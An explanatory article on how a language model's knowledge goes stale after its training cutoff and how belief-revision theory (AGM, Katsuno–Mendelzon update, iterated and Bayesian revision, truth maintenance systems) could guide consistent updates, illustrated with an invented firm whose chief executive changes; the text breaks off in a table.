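# Keeping a trained model's beliefs current and consistent as the world changes

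## Where a language model's beliefs are stored and how they go out of date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of text that ends at some date. Companies later replace their chief executives and programmers rename commands in software libraries, but the model's output still reflects what was true when the text ended. Updating a model means replacing what has changed and leaving the rest alone, and an update can fail to do either.

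Researchers often call the claims a model treats as true its beliefs. Here, a belief is a claim that the model asserts, relies on or acts on across varied prompts. A model that names different people as a firm's chief executive depending on how the question is worded therefore has no settled belief about who holds the job. Using the word this way leaves open whether the model has inner experience.

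### Training, weights and the cutoff

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that together determine which word it predicts next. During training, a program runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely, and repeats this across the whole collection of training text.

Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, divides training into three stages. The first, pretraining, takes several months and uses text scraped from the internet to produce a general text-completer. The second adds higher-quality material from particular domains. The third, post-training, turns the text-completer into an assistant with a steady persona, better reasoning and the ability to use tools. Anthropic (2026) gives much the same outline for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, and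 lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models among the training data.

When post-training ends, the developer fixes the weights and releases the model. Conversations with the model don't change the weights. Training also doesn't produce a list of facts that someone could look through and correct. If thousands of training articles name Ana as the head of a firm, the model becomes more likely to produce "Ana" after words like "the head of the firm is", but no entry records the claim, the articles it came from, or the other claims that depend on it.

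The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that a model may not know about events after its cutoff and may answer questions about them inaccurately.

### Weights, prompt and outside store

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without information supplied in the prompt. Of the three places where a model's beliefs can be stored, the weights are the largest and the hardest to change.

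The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far, and usually a set of standing instructions from the developer, known as the system prompt. Some beliefs are stored only in the prompt, so the model loses them if that text is removed. For example, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Both dates fell after the models' training cutoff, so Anthropic described the events in a system prompt. The prompt, quoted in Willison (2026), includes the remark that "Claude knows about them only from this notice."

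A model's belief about the current date can also be outdated. Shankar asked models what day it was and found that their answers tended to fall near the point where their factual knowledge ended. The comparison excluded recent OpenAI models because OpenAI inserts the real date into every request.

An outside store is anything the model can consult but does not contain, such as the web, a company's database, or the notes that an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) writes to look up in later sessions. Text in a store has no effect until a program copies it into the prompt. A model that searches the web can therefore answer a question from fresh pages, but it retains nothing from them afterward. Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* says this of search tools in general, noting that in a new conversation the model again has only what it learned before its training cutoff.

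The weights, the prompt and the agent's memory can hold different versions of the same claim. For example, the weights may make "Ana" the more likely answer, while "Ben" appears in the prompt and "Ana" in a year-old note in the agent's memory. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that it will use the newest version.

### How old a new model already is

Some of this ageing happens before a model's release. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. OpenAI released the model a little over four months later, on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

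Claude Fable 5.2 was further out of date at release than its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, although it was the better model in other respects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff in June. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the newer model's release date as 9 November, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists its cutoff as June 2026 too.

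This can happen, by Shankar's account, because pretraining is the slow and expensive part of building a model. While one team runs it, others keep improving the most recent finished base model and release the results as minor versions, so several releases can share one base. Each version adds new skills, but most new knowledge of the world comes only with the next pretraining run.

A model's knowledge is already out of date at release, and it gets older over the long time that people go on using the model. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when the model's knowledge will be at least fourteen months old.

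A single cutoff date also hides unevenness in how current a model's knowledge is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026 as the cutoff but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that model's card to 2 September 2026, so its knowledge was then about five or nineteen months old, depending on the subject. Anthropic publishes one date for "reliable knowledge" and another for training data. The two coincide for Fable 5.1, but for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's developer table gives February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff, while its help page says the training data ran to July 2025. Part of the reason for this unevenness is that the training text contains relatively little about recent events, as Shankar notes.

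A model's knowledge may also end before its published cutoff. Shankar quizzed models on dated news events and estimated that the knowledge of Claude Opus 5, which has a published cutoff of May 2026, extended no later than that of previous models with a January cutoff. Questions about software package versions gave the same result. Shankar calls all of these figures estimates, and one outsider's quiz is modest evidence against a developer's own statement. Still, a user who needs facts from spring 2026 would be unwise to assume that Opus 5 has them.

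Some developers publish no cutoff date for their models. Jozefiak checked 20 current models in mid-September 2026 and found published cutoffs for 10. That count is slightly low because it omits Google's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jozefiak found none for any model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

### Ana, Ben and the two ways to be wrong

An invented firm makes it easier to see what an update has to do. The facts about it are these:

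- Ana is chief executive until 1 March, when Ben takes over.
- The chief executive signs contracts.
- Ana also sits on the board, both before and after the change.
- Executives may enter the building, and so may board members.

Before 1 March, it follows that Ana signs contracts and may enter the building. The first conclusion depends only on her being chief executive. The second also follows from her seat on the board, which is enough on its own to let her in.

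On 1 March the first conclusion loses its only support and must be dropped. Ben now signs contracts. Ana may still enter the building because she has a board seat. Some claims about Ana as chief executive also remain true, including that she held the post in February and signed contracts then.

A model that learns of Ben's appointment but still sends contracts to Ana is under-revising, which means keeping a belief that has lost its support. Turning Ana away at the door would be over-revision, which means dropping a belief that is still supported. A model that forgot everything it knew about Ana would get full marks on a test that checked only for under-revision. Formal theories of belief change, some of them decades older than language models, propose general rules for which beliefs to drop and which to keep.

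The example also separates stale beliefs from inconsistent ones, which are easy to confuse. A stale belief was once true, and the model still treats it as true although the world has changed. A model whose training text ends in January might believe that Ana is chief executive and that Ana signs contracts. In April both beliefs are stale, but they agree with each other. Checking the model's beliefs against one another would not reveal the problem, because the evidence is outside the model.

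A contradiction is a pair of beliefs that cannot both be true, and it can arise even if the world hasn't changed. If the training text gives two different founding years for a firm, a model may state one year in some contexts and the other elsewhere, and at least one of them was wrong from the start. Comparing the model's answers is enough to detect the error, but not to decide which answer to drop.

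Correcting one outdated belief can make a model's beliefs inconsistent. Suppose a developer corrects the January model so that it names Ben as chief executive, but changes nothing else. Its beliefs were outdated but consistent with each other. They are now that Ben is chief executive, that the chief executive signs contracts, and that Ana signs them. This is arguably worse for a person relying on the model, because the correct answer about Ben gives them no warning that the answer about contracts is wrong.

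Developers have three main ways to make such a correction. Knowledge editing makes a small change to the weights, meant to alter one fact or a batch of facts. Retraining trains the model again on newer text, which can change many beliefs at once. Retrieval fetches current text from an outside store and adds it to the prompt before the model answers, leaving the weights unchanged.

### Whether a model has beliefs at all

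Suppose an assistant correctly names Ben as chief executive and then, a few steps later, prepares a contract for Ana's signature. Who should have prevented this depends on what sort of thing a language model is, and researchers disagree about that. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) sets out twelve open problems with changing what a model holds true, four of which concern whether models have editable beliefs at all.

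Perhaps the model is an agent with a single set of beliefs that it keeps in some kind of order. Post-training gives this view some support, since it aims to produce one assistant with a steady character. Hase and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people could talk chatbots into some false claims but not others, which looks at least a little like conviction. If this view is right, the model itself has to keep its beliefs coherent. Once somebody supplies the news about Ben, the model should work out the consequence for contracts, and the developer is responsible for training a model that does so.

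Hase and colleagues ask, however, why a small amount of further training on pairs of inputs and outputs should set off whatever process a model has for revising its beliefs. People revise their beliefs when they hear something and think about it. Changing a model's weights from outside is a different sort of event, and it might install "Ben" without engaging any such process. So even if models are agents, an edit to the weights won't necessarily bring the benefit.

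Pretraining suggests another picture. The text comes from a vast number of authors who wrote in different years and disagreed with each other, and predicting it well means continuing each of them in character. On this view, a model simulates agents and expresses the beliefs of whichever author the prompt calls up. If it is asked to continue a newspaper story from February, "Ana" is the right answer even in April. Two simulated authors can contradict each other without the model being at fault, so coherence should only be expected within one of them. The contract went to Ana because the model at some point began simulating the wrong author. To prevent this, the developer has to decide which simulated author an update should reach (presumably the assistant), and whoever writes the prompt has to make sure that this author is the one who answers.

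One can also view a model as something closer to a database, a passive container for data that people choose and maintain. Much research on editing already treats models this way. Hase and colleagues describe the usual unit as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*), and the basic operation as replacing the old object with a new one. A database does not update a company's signatory when its chief executive changes unless somebody has programmed it to, so the person who changes the chief executive entry also has to change the signatory entry. Keeping a model coherent is therefore entirely the curators' responsibility, and a heavy one, because the weights contain no index of which entries depend on which.

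Each of these pictures may be partly right. A model fresh from pretraining looks most like a simulator, and post-training seems to make it more like an agent, though how much more is unclear. Much of the practical work can go ahead without settling this. For example, anyone can ask a model in forty different ways who signs the firm's contracts, then give it a contract to send and see who it sends it to.

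## Deciding what a correct update should change: the theory of belief revision

Scoring such a test requires a list of correct answers. When a firm is described by only four facts, it is easy to see that after Ben's appointment the model should send contracts to Ben and still let Ana into the building. Less obvious cases need general rules, which philosophers and computer scientists have sought since the 1970s in a field called belief revision.

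The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in a joint paper in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had been working on conditional sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) still treats AGM and its offshoots as the core of the subject.

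### Belief sets and three operations

In AGM, a belief set K is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from its members. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Anyone whose belief set contains "Ana is chief executive" therefore also believes "Ana or Ben is chief executive", along with infinitely many other sentences. No person or program manages this. The philosopher Isaac Levi answered that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. A belief set is therefore a poor description of what a language model does, but it can serve as a standard for evaluating the model.

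AGM has three operations on belief sets:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever now follows, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. It adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where K is the belief set and ¬p means "not p". For example, a reasoner who learns that Ana doesn't sign contracts first stops believing that she does, then adds the new belief. Adding it first would create a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic. The belief set would then contain all sentences, and the old beliefs could not be recovered from it.

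AGM sets conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable method of revision should meet, but it doesn't prescribe a single correct method. The first six postulates in this table are basic, and the last two are supplementary.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The new information ends up among the beliefs. |
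| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing comes in except p and what follows from p together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p doesn't contradict the old beliefs, they all stay. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | A revision never produces a contradiction unless the news is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
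| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning "p and q" at once gives nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the beliefs after revision by p, learning both at once loses nothing either. |

The success and vacuity postulates guard only weakly against the two errors from the first section. An agent violates success if it ignores the news of Ben's appointment, and it violates vacuity if it forgets Ana's board seat on hearing something compatible with everything it believed.

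When new information does contradict an old belief, however, the postulates offer almost no protection against over-revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent can obey the AGM postulates even if it responds to every contradiction by discarding all its old beliefs and keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. Such an agent would forget the capital of France on learning that Ana has left her post. In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed splitting a belief set into parts that share no vocabulary and letting a revision change only the parts that share vocabulary with the new information. Parikh's condition is compatible with AGM but doesn't follow from it, so a model could satisfy the original postulates and still be useless after an update.

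### Which belief has to go

*Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) illustrates the main difficulty with a database containing four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four claims has to go, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

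The same problem arises with the invented firm. Suppose that in February, with Ana still in the job, a model reads in a reliable source that Ana has never signed the firm's contracts. It had believed that Ana is chief executive and that the chief executive signs contracts. It can't accept the report and keep both beliefs. The rule about contracts may be wrong, or Ana may not be chief executive.

To contract by "Ana signs contracts", the method in the 1985 paper starts with all the largest subsets of the old beliefs that don't imply it. Some of these subsets keep Ana's post and lose the rule, and others do the reverse. A selection function then picks the best subsets, and the agent keeps only the beliefs they all share. If the function picks subsets of both sorts, the agent gives up both beliefs and, after adding the news, holds only that at least one of them is false. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors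 and Makinson proved that the contractions built this way are exactly those that satisfy six basic postulates.

To define "best", Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by what he called entrenchment. An agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs first. The more a belief explains, the more entrenched it should be, so laws of nature usually outrank single facts. Adam Grove gave an equivalent account using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The agent ranks all possible worlds by plausibility, with the worlds that fit its present beliefs at the top. After revising by p, it believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where p is true. A method of revision satisfies the eight postulates exactly when it behaves as though it followed such a ranking.

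In February, the model has to compare a world where Ana is chief executive and the contract rule is false with one where the rule holds and someone else is chief executive. Ranking by explanatory power favours the rule, since it is the more general claim. Ranking by quality of evidence might favour Ana's appointment, if it appears in the firm's official filings and the rule came from an old blog post. The second ranking looks better here, but both satisfy AGM. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists as one of the theory's practical gaps that AGM needs a ranking but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. Exact revision also takes a lot of computation.

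### Revision and update

AGM also assumes that the agent's knowledge changes while the world stays the same, which matters a great deal for stale beliefs. Freund and Lehmann (1994) list this among the theory's premises in *Belief revision and rational inference*. The assumption holds when a physicist revises a theory, because the laws of physics don't change during the experiment, but it fails when a firm changes its chief executive.

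The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revision from update in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Revision incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same, while update, in their technical sense, brings beliefs into line with a world that has changed. They argued that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe update.

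In the classic illustration, a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. An agent knows only this, so it considers two worlds possible, one with just the book on the table and one with just the magazine. The agent then receives the sentence "the book is on the table".

If the sentence describes the table as it was all along, the agent should revise. Only one of the two open worlds fits the sentence, so the agent rules out the other and concludes that there is no magazine. Vacuity requires this, because the sentence contradicted nothing the agent believed.

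If somebody has since put the book on the table, the agent should update. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's method, the agent takes each world it considers possible and finds the smallest change that would make "the book is on the table" true there. The book-only world needs no change. In the magazine-only world, the smallest change is to add the book and leave the magazine, since removing the magazine would be a second change. The agent then considers all the resulting worlds possible.

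| World open at the start | Revision by "the book is on the table" | Update by "the book is on the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Book only | Stays | Stays |
| Magazine only | Ruled out | Becomes book and magazine |
| Belief about the magazine afterwards | It is not on the table | It may or may not be |

So the same old beliefs and the same new sentence can correctly lead to different conclusions, depending on whether the world has changed. Suppose a model's beliefs include that exactly one of Ana and Ben sits on a firm's pay committee, and the model is then told that Ben is a member. If the committee has not changed, Ana is not on it. If Ben has just joined, Ana may be on it too, and revision would remove her for no reason.

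Update has its own postulates. They keep success but replace vacuity with a weaker condition, under which nothing changes if the agent already believed the new sentence. The most distinctive postulate requires the agent to update each possible world separately, so updating "one of these two situations holds" must give the same result as updating each situation and combining the results. Freund and Lehmann show that this condition is inconsistent with the AGM postulates, so no operation can satisfy all the postulates of both revision and update. Katsuno and Mendelzon did not choose a single update operation, and *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) notes that none would suit all applications.

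### Keeping the old fact with its date

Most out-of-date facts in a language model call for update. The training text that named Ana as chief executive was right when it was written, and so was the documentation for a command that programmers later renamed. If a developer treats Ben's appointment as a revision, that implies the model was wrong about Ana all along, which makes the contracts she signed in February look invalid. A correct update leaves the model believing that Ana ran the firm until 1 March and that Ben has run it since.

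Attaching a time to each claim makes this easier. If a firm has only one chief executive, "Ana is chief executive" conflicts with "Ben is chief executive", but "Ana is chief executive in February" is consistent with "Ben is chief executive in April". Friedman and Halpern argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision essentially requires only that sentences keep their truth value, which a dated sentence does even if the world changes. When they replace each undated claim with a family of dated ones, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update comes very close to satisfying the requirements of AGM revision. It lacks only a complete ranking of worlds, since some may not be comparable with each other, and several later versions of revision drop that requirement.

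There are exceptions. A conflict between two founding years calls for revision, because the founding year never changed. A single report can also call for both revision and update. Suppose the model's training text ends in January, and it learns that Ben had taken over in December. Its belief about January was false from the beginning, not merely stale.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's update also handles dates poorly. Friedman and Halpern found that it always explains an observation by the most recent change possible. Suppose a model's last information about the firm is from January, and in April it reads an undated report that Ben is chief executive. If the model updates in monthly steps, it will place the handover in April and treat a contract that Ana signed in late March as valid. But it can conclude only that the handover happened some time after January, because the report doesn't say when.

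### Beliefs that rest on other beliefs

Making the fewest possible changes can give the wrong answer even in the simple case. In the old world, Ana is chief executive and signs contracts. The rules are that the firm has one chief executive and that the chief executive signs contracts. In the nearest world where Ben has the job, Ben must sign and Ana must lose the post. But no rule forbids a second person from signing, so making the fewest changes leaves Ana signing contracts alongside Ben, which is under-revision.

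Adding a rule that nobody else signs would fix this example. A more general remedy is to record that Ana's signing was only a consequence of her post. A belief base does this by listing only the sentences, usually few, that the agent accepts in their own right. The agent believes everything else because it follows from the base.

For the firm in April, an out-of-date base might contain these sentences: Ana is chief executive, there is only one chief executive, the chief executive signs contracts, Ana is on the board, executives may enter the building, and board members may enter the building. The base implies that Ana signs contracts but doesn't state it. When the news about Ben arrives, the agent gives up "Ana is chief executive" and keeps the more general rule that there is only one. It then no longer concludes that Ana signs contracts, because nothing left in the base implies it. It still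 concludes that she may enter the building, because she is on the board. Both results are correct, and nobody had to list them in advance.

Two agents can hold all the same beliefs and still have different belief bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, Bob now expects her not to, and each has revised correctly.

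This complicates testing language models. A tester who asked Abe and Bob only about the party and Smith's vote would have found no difference between them before the update. To work out what each should answer afterward, the tester also has to know which of their beliefs depend on which.

Belief bases also bear on the longest-running dispute about AGM, which concerns a contraction postulate called recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If an agent gives up p and later adds it back, recovery requires all the original beliefs to return. The postulate was meant to stop contraction from removing too much, and it works in simple cases. For example, someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it, seems to regain all their original beliefs.

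In one counterexample, you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you stop believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. Recovery now requires you to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, even though your only source for that is a novel. This happens because a belief set contains every consequence of its members, including "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". The contraction leaves that conditional in place, so learning that she had a child restores the belief that she had a son. The problem doesn't arise for a belief base containing only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", because it doesn't contain the conditional as a separate item.

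Getting rid of recovery while keeping belief sets has proved difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes severe withdrawal as the most plausible attempt, but shows that it has an absurd consequence. For any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them forces the agent to give up the other. If a scholar could give up her belief about where her car is and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she couldn't give up the belief about Shakespeare without also giving up the one about her car. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for recovery has won wide acceptance. The dispute matters most when a developer wants to remove a belief without replacing it, for example because its only source was fraudulent. It matters less for revision, because a contraction that violates recovery can still yield, through the Levi identity, a revision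 that satisfies all eight postulates.

### One change after another

A deployed model needs many updates, but AGM's postulates describe one revision of one belief set, so they offer little guidance on sequences of updates. Friedman and Halpern give an abstract example that applies well to the firm. A model believes that Ana is on the board and, more firmly, that Ben is. It then learns that they aren't both on the board, so it gives up the weaker belief, the one about Ana. If the model had first read a solid confirmation of Ana's seat, it should give up the belief about Ben instead. But the model already believed that Ana was on the board, so the confirmation didn't change its belief set. If revision depends only on the belief set, the model must give up the same belief in both cases.

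The usual response is to revise the ranking of worlds along with the beliefs. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to prevent improper responses to a series of observations, and added four more:

- If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Learning something vague and then something more specific is the same as learning only the specific thing.
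- If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Later news that contradicts earlier news cancels it completely.
- If K ∗ q contains p, then so does (K ∗ p) ∗ q. Learning p first can't make an agent lose p on learning q, if q alone would have led it to believe p.
- If K ∗ q doesn't contain ¬p, then neither does (K ∗ p) ∗ q. Learning p first can't make q count against p.

The second postulate has caused the most trouble. Darwiche and Pearl first proposed it as a condition on belief sets, and Freund and Lehmann proved that this form contradicts AGM. If p is a contradiction and q is a logical truth, then q implies ¬p, so the postulate gives (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Revising any belief set by a contradiction produces the set of all sentences, so the left side is the same for every K. Revising a consistent K by a logical truth changes nothing, so the right side is K itself. All consistent belief sets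 would then have to be identical. The 1997 version avoids the contradiction by revising whole belief states, which include the ranking, instead of belief sets alone.

The postulate can still force an agent to forget too much. Suppose a model reads that Ben is chief executive and lives in Leeds, and a correction then says that Ben is not chief executive. Because the correction contradicts the earlier report as a whole, the postulate requires the model to hold the beliefs it would have if it had read only the correction, so it no longer knows where Ben lives. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl’s Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams also prove that the four postulates conflict, in a strong sense, with Parikh's condition that a revision should leave unrelated beliefs alone. They still call Darwiche and Pearl's approach the dominant one and say that no fully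 satisfactory solution exists within classical AGM.

The postulates allow very different policies, and the choice has practical consequences. Almeida and Casals describe several, including conservative and moderate revision. Conservative revision by p moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the top of the ranking and leaves the rest in their old order. Moderate revision puts every p-world above every non-p-world.

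Suppose a model believes that Ana runs a firm from London, and it ranks the possible worlds, from most to least plausible, as Ana and London, Ben and London, Ana and Leeds, Ben and Leeds. It learns that Ben is in charge, and then that the firm's office is in Leeds. Under conservative revision, the news about Ben moves "Ben and London" to the top and changes nothing else. When the model then rules out London, the most plausible remaining world is "Ana and Leeds", so it goes back to believing that Ana runs the firm, even though the news about Leeds had nothing to do with her. Moderate revision would have moved both Ben worlds to the top, and the model would have correctly concluded that Ben runs the firm from Leeds. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) cites the conservative policy as a case where new information keeps its priority only until newer information arrives. This is a serious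 fault in a method for keeping a model current, because an update should survive the next one.

### News that an agent should refuse

Success is the most controversial revision postulate, because an agent that satisfies it believes whatever it hears. If a company's assistant gets a message saying "I am the new chief executive, send all contracts to me", it shouldn't revise its beliefs about who runs the company.

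In credibility-limited revision, the agent first checks whether the input belongs to a set C of sentences that it would find credible. If so, the agent revises as usual, and otherwise it leaves its beliefs as they are. In David Makinson's variant, the agent instead rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs. In selective revision, the agent may accept part of the input by revising with a weaker sentence that the input implies.

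These ideas also apply to update, where an agent may have reason to think that a reported change couldn't have happened. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to move a cup to a table and fill it. The cup may be intact or broken. Ordinary update can produce a full, broken cup, because the agent has to accept the whole report in every world it considers possible. One credibility-limited version drops the world where the cup is broken, which amounts to concluding that the cup was intact. Another leaves the broken cup where it was. Aravanis and Koutras let the agent weaken the report separately in each world, so the broken cup ends up empty on the table.

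All of these methods specify what an agent should do once it knows which claims to trust. They don't cover how to judge credibility, which is most of the work for a model reading the open web.

### Degrees of belief

In AGM, an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't. In the Bayesian alternative, an agent assigns each claim a probability and updates that probability by conditioning on evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the new probability is P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

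Suppose that in April a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Ana still being chief executive and 0.1 to Ben having replaced her. It then reads a report that Ben is chief executive. If the report comes from a careful newspaper that would publish it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false, the probability of Ben rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.018), or about 0.82. If it comes from a site that would publish it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, the probability rises only to about 0.18. The calculation accounts for the quality of the source through these publication probabilities, so it needs no separate list of credible sentences.

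The standard argument for this approach is that an agent whose probabilities obey the laws of probability avoids Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are certain to lose money. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to "Ana is chief executive" and also 0.6 to its negation should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Ana is chief executive, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if she isn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly one dollar, so the buyer loses 20 cents either way. Hase and colleagues accept the argument and measured a small language model against an ideal Bayesian, which they treat as the gold standard.

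Revision and update can also both be treated as conditioning. Friedman and Halpern start from an agent that ranks whole histories of the world by plausibility and discards the histories that its observations rule out. The result is revision if the agent is certain at the start that the facts never change, and update if it allows for change but expects as little of it as possible. A Bayesian can do the same with probabilities over histories, which helps with stale beliefs. If one chief executive in ten leaves each year, the probability that Ana still has the job falls to about 0.81 after two years without news. A model could therefore become less sure of an old fact before receiving any evidence that the fact has changed, whereas in AGM beliefs change only when new information arrives.

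Bayesian conditioning is undefined for evidence with probability zero, so an agent that was certain of something false can't use it to correct the mistake. AGM does have a definite procedure for revising beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Bayesians also need prior probabilities for everything, much as AGM needs a ranking.

### From the theory to a language model

Hase and colleagues take up the Bayesian standard and ask whether anyone could define what a model should believe after an edit. The theories above help with some of the problems they raise much more than with others.

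What a piece of evidence supports depends on what the agent already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence about ravens. The apple proves the claim if it was the last unseen object in the world and every raven seen so far was black, but it counts for almost nothing if many objects remain unseen. Two agents with different background beliefs, like Abe and Bob, can therefore draw different conclusions from the same news without either being irrational. A tester who finds a model's conclusion odd must determine whether the model reasoned badly or started from unusual beliefs. Hase and colleagues suggest checking the relevant background beliefs first, by questioning the model or examining its internal activity. This is workable when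 the relevant beliefs are few and someone can guess what they are.

New information can also leave many possible worlds open. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both some other nationality. Under Grove's ranking, the agent keeps all the worlds that tie for most plausible, so it can believe only that the two men share a nationality. This seems the right answer when the worlds are equally plausible, and a test could accept it. But editing tests often measure the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, such as "American", and neither the ranking nor Bayes' rule supplies that number without a prior that someone has to justify. The same problem arises even with simple negative facts. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street isn't enough to work out where the prime minister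 lives now.

The problem of missing context seems the easiest to reduce. An edit typically arrives as a pair, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard this would want to know who said it, and whether they meant the tower in Seattle. The pair also has no date, so it doesn't determine whether the Space Needle has moved or was in London all along. Katsuno and Mendelzon's work shows that these two readings can have different consequences. Credibility-limited change and Bayesian conditioning can both use information about the source, and dated sentences can record the time. These theories can't reconstruct missing context, but developers could supply it with each edit.

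However, a model that screens its inputs for credibility might refuse a true but surprising correction. This conflicts with Hase and colleagues' aim of making a model fully corrigible, by which they mean that it would accept any edit from its trusted overseers, however much the edit conflicts with its other beliefs. A developer could resolve this conflict by giving their own edits priority and screening everything else, but that wouldn't determine which other beliefs should change after an edit. For example, if a developer tests an editing method by making a model believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear what the model should then believe about the rocks the Apollo astronauts brought back. Nobody has a ranking of possible worlds that covers such a case, so these extreme tests, which would show the most about a method's power, are also the hardest to grade.

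Finally, keeping beliefs coherent takes computing time. An agent that spends that time tracing every consequence of Ben's appointment isn't doing its assigned work. AGM's ideal reasoner doesn't face this problem because it has unlimited capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several models of belief change for agents with limited resources, going back to principles that Gilbert Harman proposed in 1986, and finite belief bases reduce the load by storing fewer sentences. Both can describe an agent that stops short of full coherence. How much effort an update deserves still depends on what the agent is about to do. An assistant with a contract to send this afternoon should work out who signs contracts, but can leave the question of who may enter the building until it comes up.

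## Recording the reasons for each belief: truth maintenance systems

An assistant that needs to send a contract can find the new signatory quickly if it has a record of why Ana used to sign. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program that keeps such records, called a truth maintenance system. It stores the reasons for each belief, called justifications, and each justification lists the other beliefs it depends on. When a belief loses all its justifications, the program withdraws it.

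### Nodes, justifications and labels

A truth maintenance system works alongside a second program that does the reasoning. As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, the reasoning program applies the rules of its subject and reports every inference to the truth maintenance system, which then works out what to believe given all the inferences so far.

A truth maintenance system treats each claim as a node with no internal structure. The reasoning program may use the rule "the chief executive signs contracts" to infer that Ana signs, but the system records only that one node supports another. It labels a node "in" if the claim is among its current beliefs and "out" otherwise. Labeling a claim "out" doesn't mean that its opposite is believed.

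In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) reduces a justification to three parts: an inlist, an outlist and a conclusion. The justification is valid when every node on the inlist is in and every node on the outlist is out, and its conclusion must then be in. If both lists are empty, the conclusion is a premise, which the system believes unconditionally. If the outlist is not empty, the conclusion is an assumption, which the system believes unless a node on the outlist comes in.

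In February, the records for the invented firm might look like this:

| Must be in | Must be out | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
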